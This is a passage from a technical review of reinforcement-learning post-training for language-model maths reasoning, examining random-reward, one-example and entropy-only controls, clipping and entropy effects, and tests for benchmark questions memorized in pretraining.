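RLOO should drift too, so its flat curves also mean that its random updates had little effect in these runs. That result may depend on the settings. Chen and colleagues list several differences between this experiment and the original one by Shao and colleagues. The learning rate was a fifth as high, the batch was half the size, the training questions came from MATH instead of DeepScaleR, and responses stopped at 1,024 tokens. Even at the same learning rate, different algorithms can take steps of different sizes. In a group of 16 responses with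 eight rewarded, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1, while RLOO's are about +0.53 and −0.53. Some optimizers, but not all, largely cancel this difference.

### How much can clipping explain?

Chen and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment several times with and without clipping, and got nearly the opposite result. With clipping, accuracy sometimes declined. Without it, accuracy often improved. They matched the original settings except for the prompt, which told the model to box its answer. (They describe the original prompt as lacking that instruction, although Shao and colleagues list it in their default system prompt.)

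They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average, or roughly four tokens in a response of 4,096, and never more than 0.2%. From the average, they calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective is at least 17.15 times as large as the correction from clipping. Using the maximum of 0.2% in the same formula would lower this bound to about 12. They conclude that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal.

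The bound compares the size of the clipping part of an update with the size of the rest, but the clipping explanation also depends on whether the clipping part keeps pointing in the same direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates, while an effect that always points the same way grows in direct proportion. If the clipping part were 1/17 the size of the rest and never changed direction, the two totals would be equal after about 17² = 289 updates, or about 36 steps of a 300-step run at eight updates per step. The true clipping effect may be much smaller than the bound allows, and may partly cancel out across updates. The bound shows that clipping contributes little to a typical update, but it does not rule out an effect over a whole run.

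The runs without clipping are better evidence because they show directly that random-reward training can raise accuracy when clipping is absent. Mao and colleagues also report gains in a set of 55 runs, most of them with random rewards, where clipping was switched on but never took effect. No token's ratio left the 0.8–1.2 range in any of the 27,500 steps.

| Study | Clipping active | No clipping |
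|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Consistent gains | No average gain, but some runs reach high accuracy |
| Oertell and colleagues | PPO and GRPO move up or down | RLOO and REBEL stay flat |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy can decline | Accuracy often improves |
| Mao and colleagues | Large gains in some runs | Gains occur with clipping switched on but inactive |

Accuracy can therefore rise without clipping. Clipping may still make gains more consistent in some setups, as Shao and colleagues found, but the closest replication did not reproduce that result.

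### Entropy falls with clipping and rises without it

The two groups agree that clipping concentrates the model's output distribution. Shao and colleagues saw higher token probabilities with clipping, and Chen and colleagues saw policy entropy fall steadily with clipping and rise without it.

Chen and colleagues show that random rewards can change a model's entropy, in a direction that depends on how confident the model already is. A common approximation includes only a larger effect, in which entropy falls when likely responses get higher advantages than unlikely ones. Random rewards remove that link, so the approximation predicts no change. For a choice between two options, unclipped random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it if the probability is higher. A 60:40 choice tends to become more lopsided, while a 95:5 choice tends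 to become more even. Clipping also pushes entropy down.

Accuracy does not simply follow entropy, though. It rose in unclipped runs while entropy was also rising. Whether concentration helps depends on what the model concentrates on. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME questions, which are harder than the DeepScaleR set, the model became very confident, but its accuracy fluctuated for 20 passes through the data with little improvement.

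Entropy is still worth plotting for a random-reward run. A steady fall indicates that training is concentrating probability on fewer responses, and sampling outputs can then show what those responses have in common. A sudden rise may indicate instability. Entropy alone cannot show whether the likely responses are correct.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the model's strength. Suppose $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct. With correct rewards, the correct rollouts get a combined reward above the group average of

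$$n_c\left(1 - \frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

With random rewards, that total is zero on average. They call the difference the damage from random rewards, and argue that it is smaller for strong models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 1.75 |

The formula is symmetric, so a model with two correct rollouts has the same low expected damage as one with 14. Low damage therefore cannot by itself explain why strong models would gain and weak ones would not. Expected damage is greatest when half the rollouts are correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best-known case of a random-reward gain, started at 49.4% on MATH-500, so its expected damage would be near the maximum if it did equally well on its training questions.

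Damage measures how much of the benefit of correct rewards is missing under random ones. It is small at both ends of the table because correct rewards would add little there. That may explain why a strong model loses little when random rewards replace correct ones, but it doesn't explain why the model improves on its own starting score.

A second theorem does distinguish strong models from weak ones. When most rollouts are correct, groups where unrewarded correct rollouts outnumber rewarded wrong ones account for more of the damage than groups where the reverse is true. Chen and colleagues cite this as a reason strong models do better. But the average advantage of a correct rollout is still zero, so this theorem doesn't explain why accuracy would rise either.

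They also report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on output from R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped random-reward training. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although Shao and colleagues had found that it improved slowly under random rewards. The distilled Llama model and the much larger QwQ-32B also made steady early gains when trained on past AIME questions.

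The distilled model's starting score of 65.6% looks low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% on MATH-500 for R1-Distill-1.5B, a much smaller model that DeepSeek trained in the same way. These models write long solutions, and Chen and colleagues limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, so truncated answers may have lowered the score. If the model is right in 85% of the responses it finishes, and truncated responses count as wrong, it would score 65.6% by finishing 77% of its responses and 76.6% by finishing 90%. Shorter responses alone could therefore produce the whole 11-point gain.

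Nothing reported about the run shows that this happened, but it is easy to check. If it didn't, the starting score should be close to DeepSeek's published score for the 8B model, and the share of truncated responses should be similar before and after training. The result is good evidence that a Llama model's score can rise under random rewards, but until someone makes these checks, it is weak evidence that the model's reasoning improved.

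### Same rollouts, different checkpoints

Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and the checkpoints responded differently. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from early mid-training, the next stage, which uses selected data. Because both received the same rewarded mistakes and unrewarded correct answers, the result suggests that a model's current accuracy does not explain the gains. Training ran for 500 steps and updated only LoRA adapters, which are small weight matrices added to the model.

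| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain over 16 runs | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

Rollout quality therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues say this does not contradict Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns models that learn from their own fresh rollouts.

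For the mid-training checkpoint, the highest final score (80.0%) came from the pretraining rollouts, but the mean gain was three times as large with the checkpoint's own rollouts. The 80.0% run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 runs with pretraining rollouts gained only about 0.4 points on average. With the checkpoint's own rollouts, leaving out the best run lowers the mean gain only from 13.7 to 11.7 points, so the improvement did not depend on one lucky run.

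The prompts matter too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training and replaced the training questions with random tokens. One version kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and the markers for question and answer. The other contained only random tokens. Both used random rewards and 32 seeds, and the test always used real arithmetic questions with the normal instruction.

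The checkpoint started at 20.5%. With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%. That figure comes from one run in 32, so it isn't an estimate of the typical result. Without the instruction, every recorded score in every run stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Training without the instruction still changed the adapters, by about as much as training with it. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

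Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to produce useful behaviour, some of which random updates happen to reinforce. They also allow that the model may only become more reliable at producing answers it could already work out. A simpler possibility is that changes carry over better when the training prompt resembles the test prompt. All three explanations fit the paper's finding that training prompts don't need to contain a maths problem to improve accuracy on maths problems.

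*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on maths questions. When the random-reward training used general chat prompts instead, the model barely improved on MATH and got worse on AMC.

### Three stages of training

Mao and colleagues then trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on synthetic arithmetic, with four correct-reward runs and eight random-reward runs for each. They describe three stages:

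- Dormant: after 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The mean gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
- Receptive: at the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards 4.3.
- Autodidactic, or self-taught: 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

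The last mean combines two very different outcomes. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%. Given the overall mean, the other four must have changed by between −6 and +4 points on average.

The last stage is also less stable than its name suggests. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean random-reward gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The curves that show the stages most clearly plot the best run at each checkpoint. Random rewards had eight runs per checkpoint and correct rewards had four, so the best random-reward run is more likely to be high by chance. The means support the narrower finding that large random-reward gains become possible in mid-training but remain unreliable.

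Mid-training also changed the model's knowledge of the task. The mid-training data included material in the style of grade-school word problems and the GSM8K training questions. Practice with such problems may explain why a later random update can bring out a working method.

The random-reward runs also had an extra term in the training objective that the correct-reward runs lacked. This term does not depend on correctness, so it cannot give the model information about the right answers, but its average effect may not be zero. Researchers who want to attribute a difference to the reward alone should keep such terms the same in both conditions.

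### Reporting a random-reward control

Because researchers disagree about the mechanism, they need to report more than the final score from a random-reward control. That score could reflect clipping, drift, a repaired output format or a lucky seed.

| Report | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, learning rate, group size and updates per round of sampling | Whether clipping could act and how far the model could drift |
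| Share of tokens outside the clipping limits throughout training | Whether clipping did act |
| Policy entropy throughout training | Whether the model became more concentrated or less stable |
| Final score of every seed, with the mean | Whether gains are typical or rare |
| Truncated and unparsed responses before and after | Whether the model mainly learned to finish or format its answers |

The share of tokens outside the clipping limits overstates how often clipping has any effect, because clipping a ratio above 1.2 changes the update only if the token's advantage is positive. But even a low share doesn't prove that clipping is harmless over thousands of updates. The direct test is a second random-reward control without clipping, with the same total number of updates and several seeds. If the average gain disappears, clipping probably contributed to it. If the gain remains, clipping wasn't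 necessary for it in that set-up.

Three seeds can be too few for this control. If half of all runs succeed, as in the example with eight runs, three runs have a one-in-four chance of all succeeding or all failing, making the outcome look consistent. Even four successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 16% to 84%.

This also limits what a researcher can learn by subtracting the random-reward gain. Suppose a new reward adds 60 points at that mid-training checkpoint. Successful random-reward runs gained 45.5 to 64 points, so subtracting one of them would leave between −4 and +14.5 points. Subtracting a run that had no gain would leave all 60. Subtracting the mean gain of 26.8 would leave 33.2, which is a reasonable estimate of the new reward's average advantage if both rewards are tested with enough seeds. However, a typical pair of runs would not differ by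 that amount.

The random-reward gain varies with the checkpoint, the prompt and the algorithm, so it is not a fixed part of every other gain. Informative rewards also push the model in a consistent direction, so a run that uses them need not drift the way a random-reward run does. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy fall in some runs with almost the same settings that produced the published 21.4-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Researchers who train this model therefore cannot subtract 21.4 points from their own result. They have to run their own random-reward control and compare the full set of scores from each arm.

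## Training on one example or with no external reward

A random-reward control keeps the training questions but makes the reward uninformative. A second control keeps the correct reward but repeats a single question throughout training. A third removes the reward and trains the model only to become either more confident or less confident. The second and third have each raised a small model's score by more than 25 points, so researchers who attribute a similar gain to a new data set or reward need to rule out that either control would produce it.

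### A question about wind on a sail

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6% after GRPO training on one question. Training on 1,209 questions, including that one, also gave 73.6%. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one question and to 35.9% with 1,209.

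The 73.6% came from a geometry question. Training on another question, which the paper analyses more closely, did almost as well, with 72.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.0%. In this question, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail varies with the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's speed $V$, so $P = kAV^3$. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, so $k = 1/256$. The question asks which speed puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. That gives $V^3 = 2{,}048$ and a speed of about 12.70 miles per hour, but the answer key lists 12.8.

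The untrained model can already nearly solve this problem. It usually gets as far as the cube root, and in 128 samples it answered 12.7 or 12.70 57.8% of the time and 12.8 6.3% of the time. Each training step used 128 copies of the question, with a group of eight rollouts for each copy. If the checker accepts only 12.8, about 59% of the groups contain no rewarded rollout at first, but the other 52 or so still produce an update.

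To choose the question, Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 questions for 500 steps. They recorded the model's accuracy on each question in each pass through the data and ranked the questions by how much that accuracy varied. The sail question ranked first and the geometry question thirteenth. This selection required a full training run and the answers to all the questions. The choice of question mattered less than the ranking suggests. They trained on 14 questions one at a time, including some from the bottom of the ranking, and 12 of these runs raised MATH-500 accuracy by 28.0 to 38.4 points. The other two runs used a question with a wrong label and one that was too hard. The model almost never earned a reward on either, but its accuracy rose by 18.0 and 9.0 points, respectively.

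One-example training saves labels but not computing power. The run trained on the sail question reached its best average at step 1,540, after about 1.6 million rollouts on that one question.

### Gains after the model has learned its question

The model's accuracy on the sail question approached 100% before step 100, yet its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. When the model was trained on the geometry question instead, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. By step 1,860, the model's responses to the sail question mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its responses to test questions were still readable and it scored 74.0% on MATH-500. Steps 1,540 and 2,000 were chosen because they had the best test scores in their runs, so part of the 3.4-point rise may be luck, though the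 9.9-point rise is probably too large to be explained that way.

A question that the model always gets right should produce no GRPO update, but the training objective in these runs included a term that encourages higher entropy, and the more varied responses were occasionally wrong. When seven of eight rollouts are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one gets +0.38, so one mistake causes a sizeable update. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after step 150. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward then limits exploration by penalizing new behaviors that lead to a wrong answer on the training question, but they did not test this.

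### How much of the gain is format?

A claim like this needs a format-reward control, which the paper includes in an appendix. The table compares the appendix's results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of other methods that raise the same model's score.

| Treatment | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| No training, Qwen's template | 36.0% |
| No training, sail question and the model's own solution in the prompt | 59.0% |
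| No training, no template (Liu and colleagues) | 61.8% |
| Entropy-raising term only, 20 steps | 63.4% |
| Format reward, sail question | 65.4% |
| Correct reward, only the cube-root step of the sail question | 65.4% |
| Correct reward, sail question | 72.8% |
| Correct reward, 1,209 questions | 73.6% |

On MATH-500, the format reward reproduces 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained by training on the sail question, or 80%. The remaining gap is 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on the six-benchmark average. More frequent boxing does not explain this gap, because both trained models boxed their answers about equally often.

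Repairing the format here involves more than moving correct answers into a box. When Wang and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, the untrained model scored 35.8%. It scored 36.0% with the usual checker, so that checker was not missing many correct answers outside the box. About 40% of the untrained model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, and such responses may never reach an answer. By step 60 of training on the sail question, the share of boxed responses had risen from 59.6% to 97.4%, and accuracy to 69.8%. The next 1,800 steps added only 4.2 points of accuracy, while the share of boxed responses fell slightly. Most of the accuracy gain therefore occurred while the format was being repaired, and the last few points need another explanation.

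The choice of question affects how much one-example training gains beyond the format reward. Of the 12 successful single questions, six ended within two points of the format reward's 65.4%, and the other six reached 70.6% to 74.4%. When Wang and colleagues shortened the sail question to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", its advantage over the format reward vanished on MATH-500 and shrank to about a point in the average score. They suggest the full question gives the model more steps to vary.

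Prompting alone comes much closer to the trained score on the 7B model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail question raised its MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 79.2%. Putting the same question and a model-written solution in the untrained model's prompt gave 75.4%, while using Qwen's four official worked examples gave 59.2%. The measured gain from training is therefore 20.0 points if the baseline uses the official examples, but 3.8 points if it uses the sail question.

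On some other models, training on the full data set was clearly better than training on one question. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 43.6% on MATH-500 with one question and 57.2% with 1,209. R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 44.3% over the six benchmarks with one question and 49.1% with the full set, but its starting score is doubtful. Wang and colleagues measured 71.0% on MATH-500 before training, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. One-example training raised this to 78.0%, which is below the 84.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the model without this training.

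### Which parts of the training objective matter

The full objective has four terms: the policy-gradient term, which uses the reward; weight decay, which keeps the parameters small; the KL penalty; and the entropy term. Wang and colleagues added and removed these terms while training on the sail question:

| Terms in the objective | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL | 39.0% |
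| Entropy | 63.4% |
| Weight decay, KL and entropy | 65.4% |
| Policy gradient | 71.8% |
| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL | 70.8% |
| All four | 74.8% |
| Policy gradient and entropy | 75.6% |

The policy gradient produces most of the improvement, and weight decay and KL make no measurable difference. This distinguishes the result from grokking, which depends heavily on regularizers such as weight decay. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and only much later does well on new ones.

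The first row differs from the usual 36.0% even though the model was untrained. The training software saves models at higher numerical precision, and the saved copy of the untrained model scored 39.6%. The entropy term alone added 23.8 points to that score, rather than the published 27.4.

Changing the label shows when the reward's information matters. The accurate answer, 12.7, gave 73.4%, about the same as the 74.8% from 12.8. A large arbitrary number gave 64.4%. The model never guessed that number, so every advantage was zero and the run was effectively entropy-only. The label 4, a wrong answer the model could learn to give, produced only 57.0%, which is worse than the result with no reward.

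Wang and colleagues also corrupted labels in the 1,209-question set by changing the numbers by up to 10 or flipping their signs. The model still scored 71.8% with 60% of the labels wrong. With 90% wrong, it scored 67.8%, lower than after training on the sail question alone. The wrong labels may have done limited damage partly because the model never gave many of them as answers, and so was never rewarded for them.

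### Raising entropy and lowering it

The entropy of one token choice is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 95:5 choice has 0.20.

Raising entropy with no reward added 6.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score after four training steps and 7.0 points to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's after ten. These gains are short-lived. In Wang and colleagues' 1.5B run, accuracy soon fell to zero as the output became random.

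Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, used the same sail question but pushed entropy in the opposite direction. They gave the model no label and trained it for ten steps to be more certain of each token in its own responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 53.0% to a peak of 78.8% on MATH-500. Average scores differed by as much as a factor of two across 16 seeds, and they favoured a training temperature of 0.5 partly because scores vary widely there, which gives a better chance of a high peak. After step 10, accuracy fell even though the model kept becoming more certain. Choosing the question also required an answer key, because they selected it by how much the correctness of sampled answers varied.

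Other groups have lowered entropy on larger sets of unlabelled questions. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, found that a 7B Qwen model rewarded only for low entropy did as well as or better than one trained with GRPO on 60,000 labelled examples. They interpret the gain as elicitation of existing ability, though the audit of seven papers cast doubt on the paper's starting scores. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* measures entropy over the meanings of responses instead of their tokens, and reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 33.7% to 51.6% on mathematics benchmarks.

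"Entropy minimization" covers several different updates. If $H(y)$ is the average token entropy along a response $y$, the gradient of its expected value has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[H(y)] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta H(y)] + \mathbb{E}[H(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)].$$

Descending along the first part sharpens the choices within a response, and descending along the second makes low-entropy responses more frequent. *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that existing methods often use only one part. A paper with an entropy-only arm therefore has to state which update it used.

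Accuracy can rise whether entropy rises or falls, so the direction of the change can't fully explain the gains. General regularization doesn't explain them either, because weight decay and KL did nothing on their own. Most of the large gains were in Qwen base models that often failed to finish their answers under the test prompt. Higher entropy might break a repeating loop, and lower entropy might make the model's usual ending more reliable, so both could repair the format.

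Results on models that already answer properly support this explanation. When Gao and colleagues lowered the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its average over six benchmarks fell from 50.3% to 49.8%. A Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 49.3% to 44.5%. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) likewise attributes its large gains on Qwen2.5-Math models to starting scores at or near zero, caused by poor instruction following. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's 7.0-point gain from higher entropy fits this explanation less well, because only about 2% of its responses ended in repetition.

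A direct test would start both entropy treatments from a model that already formats its answers well. A researcher could briefly train the base model with a format reward until the share of finished, boxed answers levels off, then continue training with each entropy term alone.

| Result from the repaired model | Likely explanation of the original gain |
|---|---|
| Neither treatment helps | Format repair |
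| Only lower entropy helps | Concentration on answers that are usually right |
| Only higher entropy helps | Escape from a narrow or repetitive strategy |
| Both help | Something common to both runs, such as drift, which a random-reward arm could reveal |

### Where one example fails

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such results depend on what the model can already do, as measured by pass@k. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DeepScaleR for mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, for logic. Both models had high pass@k on the "Operation" questions from KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge, and Qwen also had high pass@k on mathematics. Both had low pass@k on SynLogic.

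| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 27.2% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Correct reward, full set | 71.0% | 82.4% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Correct reward, one selected question | 65.2% | 69.2% | 0.8% | 30.3% | 0.8% |
| Random reward | 57.5% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 26.8% | 0.0% |
| Format reward | 55.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% | 31.5% | 0.8% |
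| Lower entropy only | 70.8% | 67.2% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 0.8% |

On SynLogic, training on the full set with correct rewards added 41.1 points to Qwen's score, while training on one question added nothing. On Operation, where a completion test showed no sign of memorized questions, training on one question added 42.0 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that methods like one-example training elicit abilities the model already has, and that unfamiliar tasks need real rewards and more data. They also found little benefit from selecting the question by its variance. Qwen scored 58.7% and 63.0% on MATH-500 after training on randomly chosen examples.

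Two results in the table don't fit that conclusion neatly. Llama counts as weak at mathematics, yet lowering its entropy added 5.8 points, almost as much as the 6.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score on SynLogic from 1.5% to 10.2%.

The starting score on MATH-500 is a more serious problem. Qwen2.5-7B started at 40.8%, far below the 67.6% that *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured without a chat template. If 67.6% is a fair baseline, the one-question, random and format arms all ended below the untrained model. The mathematics results may then mostly show how well each treatment compensates for a bad prompt.

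The one-question result on logic is also weaker than it looks, because the untrained models never solved the question that the variance ranking selected and so had no rewards to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two questions that Qwen solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts. Both models learned these questions within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. This is better evidence that one-example training has limits, because this time the models had rewards to learn from.

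### Few examples, wrong labels and self-generated rewards

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, avoided the unsolvable-question problem by keeping only questions that each model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. They compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using as few as eight randomly drawn questions.

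When trained on eight mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its maximum training reward, and by then its MATH-500 score had risen 29.7 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. After reaching that reward level, the two Qwen models trained on mathematics gained at most 1.5 more points on MATH-500, much less than the 9.9-point average rise with the geometry question. Qwen did about as well on mathematics and science with eight questions as with 2,048, but Llama needed at least 512 to generalize well.

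To test noisy labels, Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. The model can learn such labels, as it learned the label 4 for the sail question, so this is a harder test than randomly changing the numbers. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Once 50% were wrong, Llama got worse on mathematics and science, and Qwen got worse on graph puzzles. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast regardless of the share of wrong labels, which suggests it was memorizing them.

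Self-generated rewards did worst. Self-certainty, an intrinsic confidence measure that replaces the outcome reward (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024), eventually led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting brought lasting gains only to the mathematics-specialized Qwen model. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on one output. The successful confidence runs of Gao and colleagues lasted ten steps, and those in *Mirage or Method?* lasted 300, so they may have stopped before a similar collapse.

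GRPO can make majority voting less stable. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that GRPO's normalization gives the largest advantages when few rollouts agree with the majority label, which is when that label is least reliable. Removing the normalization raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score under majority voting from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

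Rahman and colleagues looked for a property of the model that predicts whether it will generalize. On mathematics, faithfulness predicted generalization. A response is faithful if its reasoning supports its final answer, as judged by another language model, and Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them. Variety of output was not a good predictor, since Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's. Faithfulness alone no longer separated the models well on science and graph puzzles, but variety among faithful responses worked in all three domains. However, a handful of model and domain pairs is a small sample for establishing a predictor.

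An intervention on Llama-3.2-3B gives stronger evidence. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on 43,500 mathematics questions, with either full reasoning or only final solutions, and then ran reinforcement learning. Under scarce data and majority voting, only the versions trained on full reasoning improved substantially. Another 52 billion tokens of mathematical pretraining beforehand enlarged the gains and extended them to noisy labels. Fine-tuning on reasoning also changes a model's format, response length and starting accuracy, so the experiment shows that preparation matters but not that faithfulness is the reason. The set-up also matters, since the instruction-tuned comparison model did not improve in these runs but had gained 10.8 points in the earlier eight-question run.

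### Adding the two arms

Experiments testing a claim about a data set should include a one-example arm, and those testing a claim about a reward should include an entropy-only arm in addition to the random and format arms.

| Claim | Extra arm | If it matches the full method | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new data set improves reasoning | Correct reward on one question | These tests show no benefit from the other questions | The other questions contributed something |
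| A new reward improves reasoning | Entropy term with no reward | The gain did not require this reward | The reward contributed something beyond the entropy change |
| A reward for confidence improves reasoning | Format reward, and an entropy-raising term | The gain may be format repair | Confidence itself may have helped |

For the one-example arm, the researcher should draw at least three questions at random from those the untrained model sometimes solves, and report each result. A hand-picked question could make the arm look too strong, and a question the model never solves would produce no reward. All other settings should match the full run.

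The entropy-only arm should use the same entropy coefficient as the main run. The training library verl included an entropy term by default in the pipeline that Wang and colleagues used, so a researcher may be using one without having chosen it. Because these gains can peak within 4 to 20 steps and then vanish, the arm needs frequent checkpoints, several seeds, and a separate set of questions for choosing when to stop.

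A claim that one-example training matches full-data training also needs a margin of error. Suppose three runs on a full data set average 73.6%, three one-example runs average 72.8%, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 0.82, and with so few runs its 95% interval extends from −1.5 to +3.1. Training on the other questions could therefore still add 3 points on this test. Confirming a true advantage of 0.8 points would take about 25 runs of each kind. A harder test on which the one-example runs fall clearly behind would show with fewer runs that the rest of the data matters.

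## Checking for test questions seen in pretraining

Single-example training and entropy training produced their largest gains on Qwen base models tested on MATH-500. Those models had probably already seen many of the test questions, because developers pretrain on web text, and the web contains copies of public benchmarks with worked solutions.

Any reward can look useful if the model has memorized test questions, because training can raise the score just by making recall more likely. Suppose a model has memorized the solutions to 200 of 500 test questions but reproduces only half of them under the test prompt. On the other 100, it repeats itself, stops early or switches to another approach. If training raises the share it reproduces from 50% to 90%, the model gains 80 correct answers, or 16 percentage points, without getting better at mathematics. An update could do this under any reward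 by helping the model finish its answers or by favouring its most likely continuation.

Subtracting the untrained model's score doesn't remove the problem. Both models have memorized the same questions, but the trained one recalls them more often.

### Finishing a truncated question

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for memorized questions by giving a model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question, without a chat template, and having it continue the text with greedy decoding. The completion rate is the share of questions whose missing part the model reproduces exactly.

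One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 for which $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power. Given only the opening words, which don't mention $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the problem word for word and gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed the same opening as a different problem.

The table shows completion rates when the model is given the first 60% of each question. LiveMathBench is a collection of recent mathematics problems, and the version used here is from May 2025. Minerva Math is a set of science and mathematics questions from 2022.

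| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both Qwen models completed many questions from the older competitions and none from the two newest tests, which were released after the models. Wu and colleagues got the same MATH-500 rates when they ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Minerva Math is also older than the models, but Qwen completed only one of its 272 questions, so a benchmark's age alone does not show that a model has memorized it.

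The share of each question shown to the model matters because the ends of questions are often predictable. Given the first 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and Llama completed three, though neither model can have memorized them. Showing only the first 60% or 40% therefore gives a clearer result.

A second measure counts how often the continuation contains the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 36 of 83 AMC questions correctly from the first 40% of each question, and 44 from the full text. On MATH-500, it answered 53.6% correctly from the first 60% and 72.2% from the full text. This measure is less useful on hard tests. On LiveMathBench, the model's accuracy was 2% with truncated questions, but only 7% with complete ones. The completion rate doesn't have this weakness, because a model can reproduce a memorized question it can't solve.

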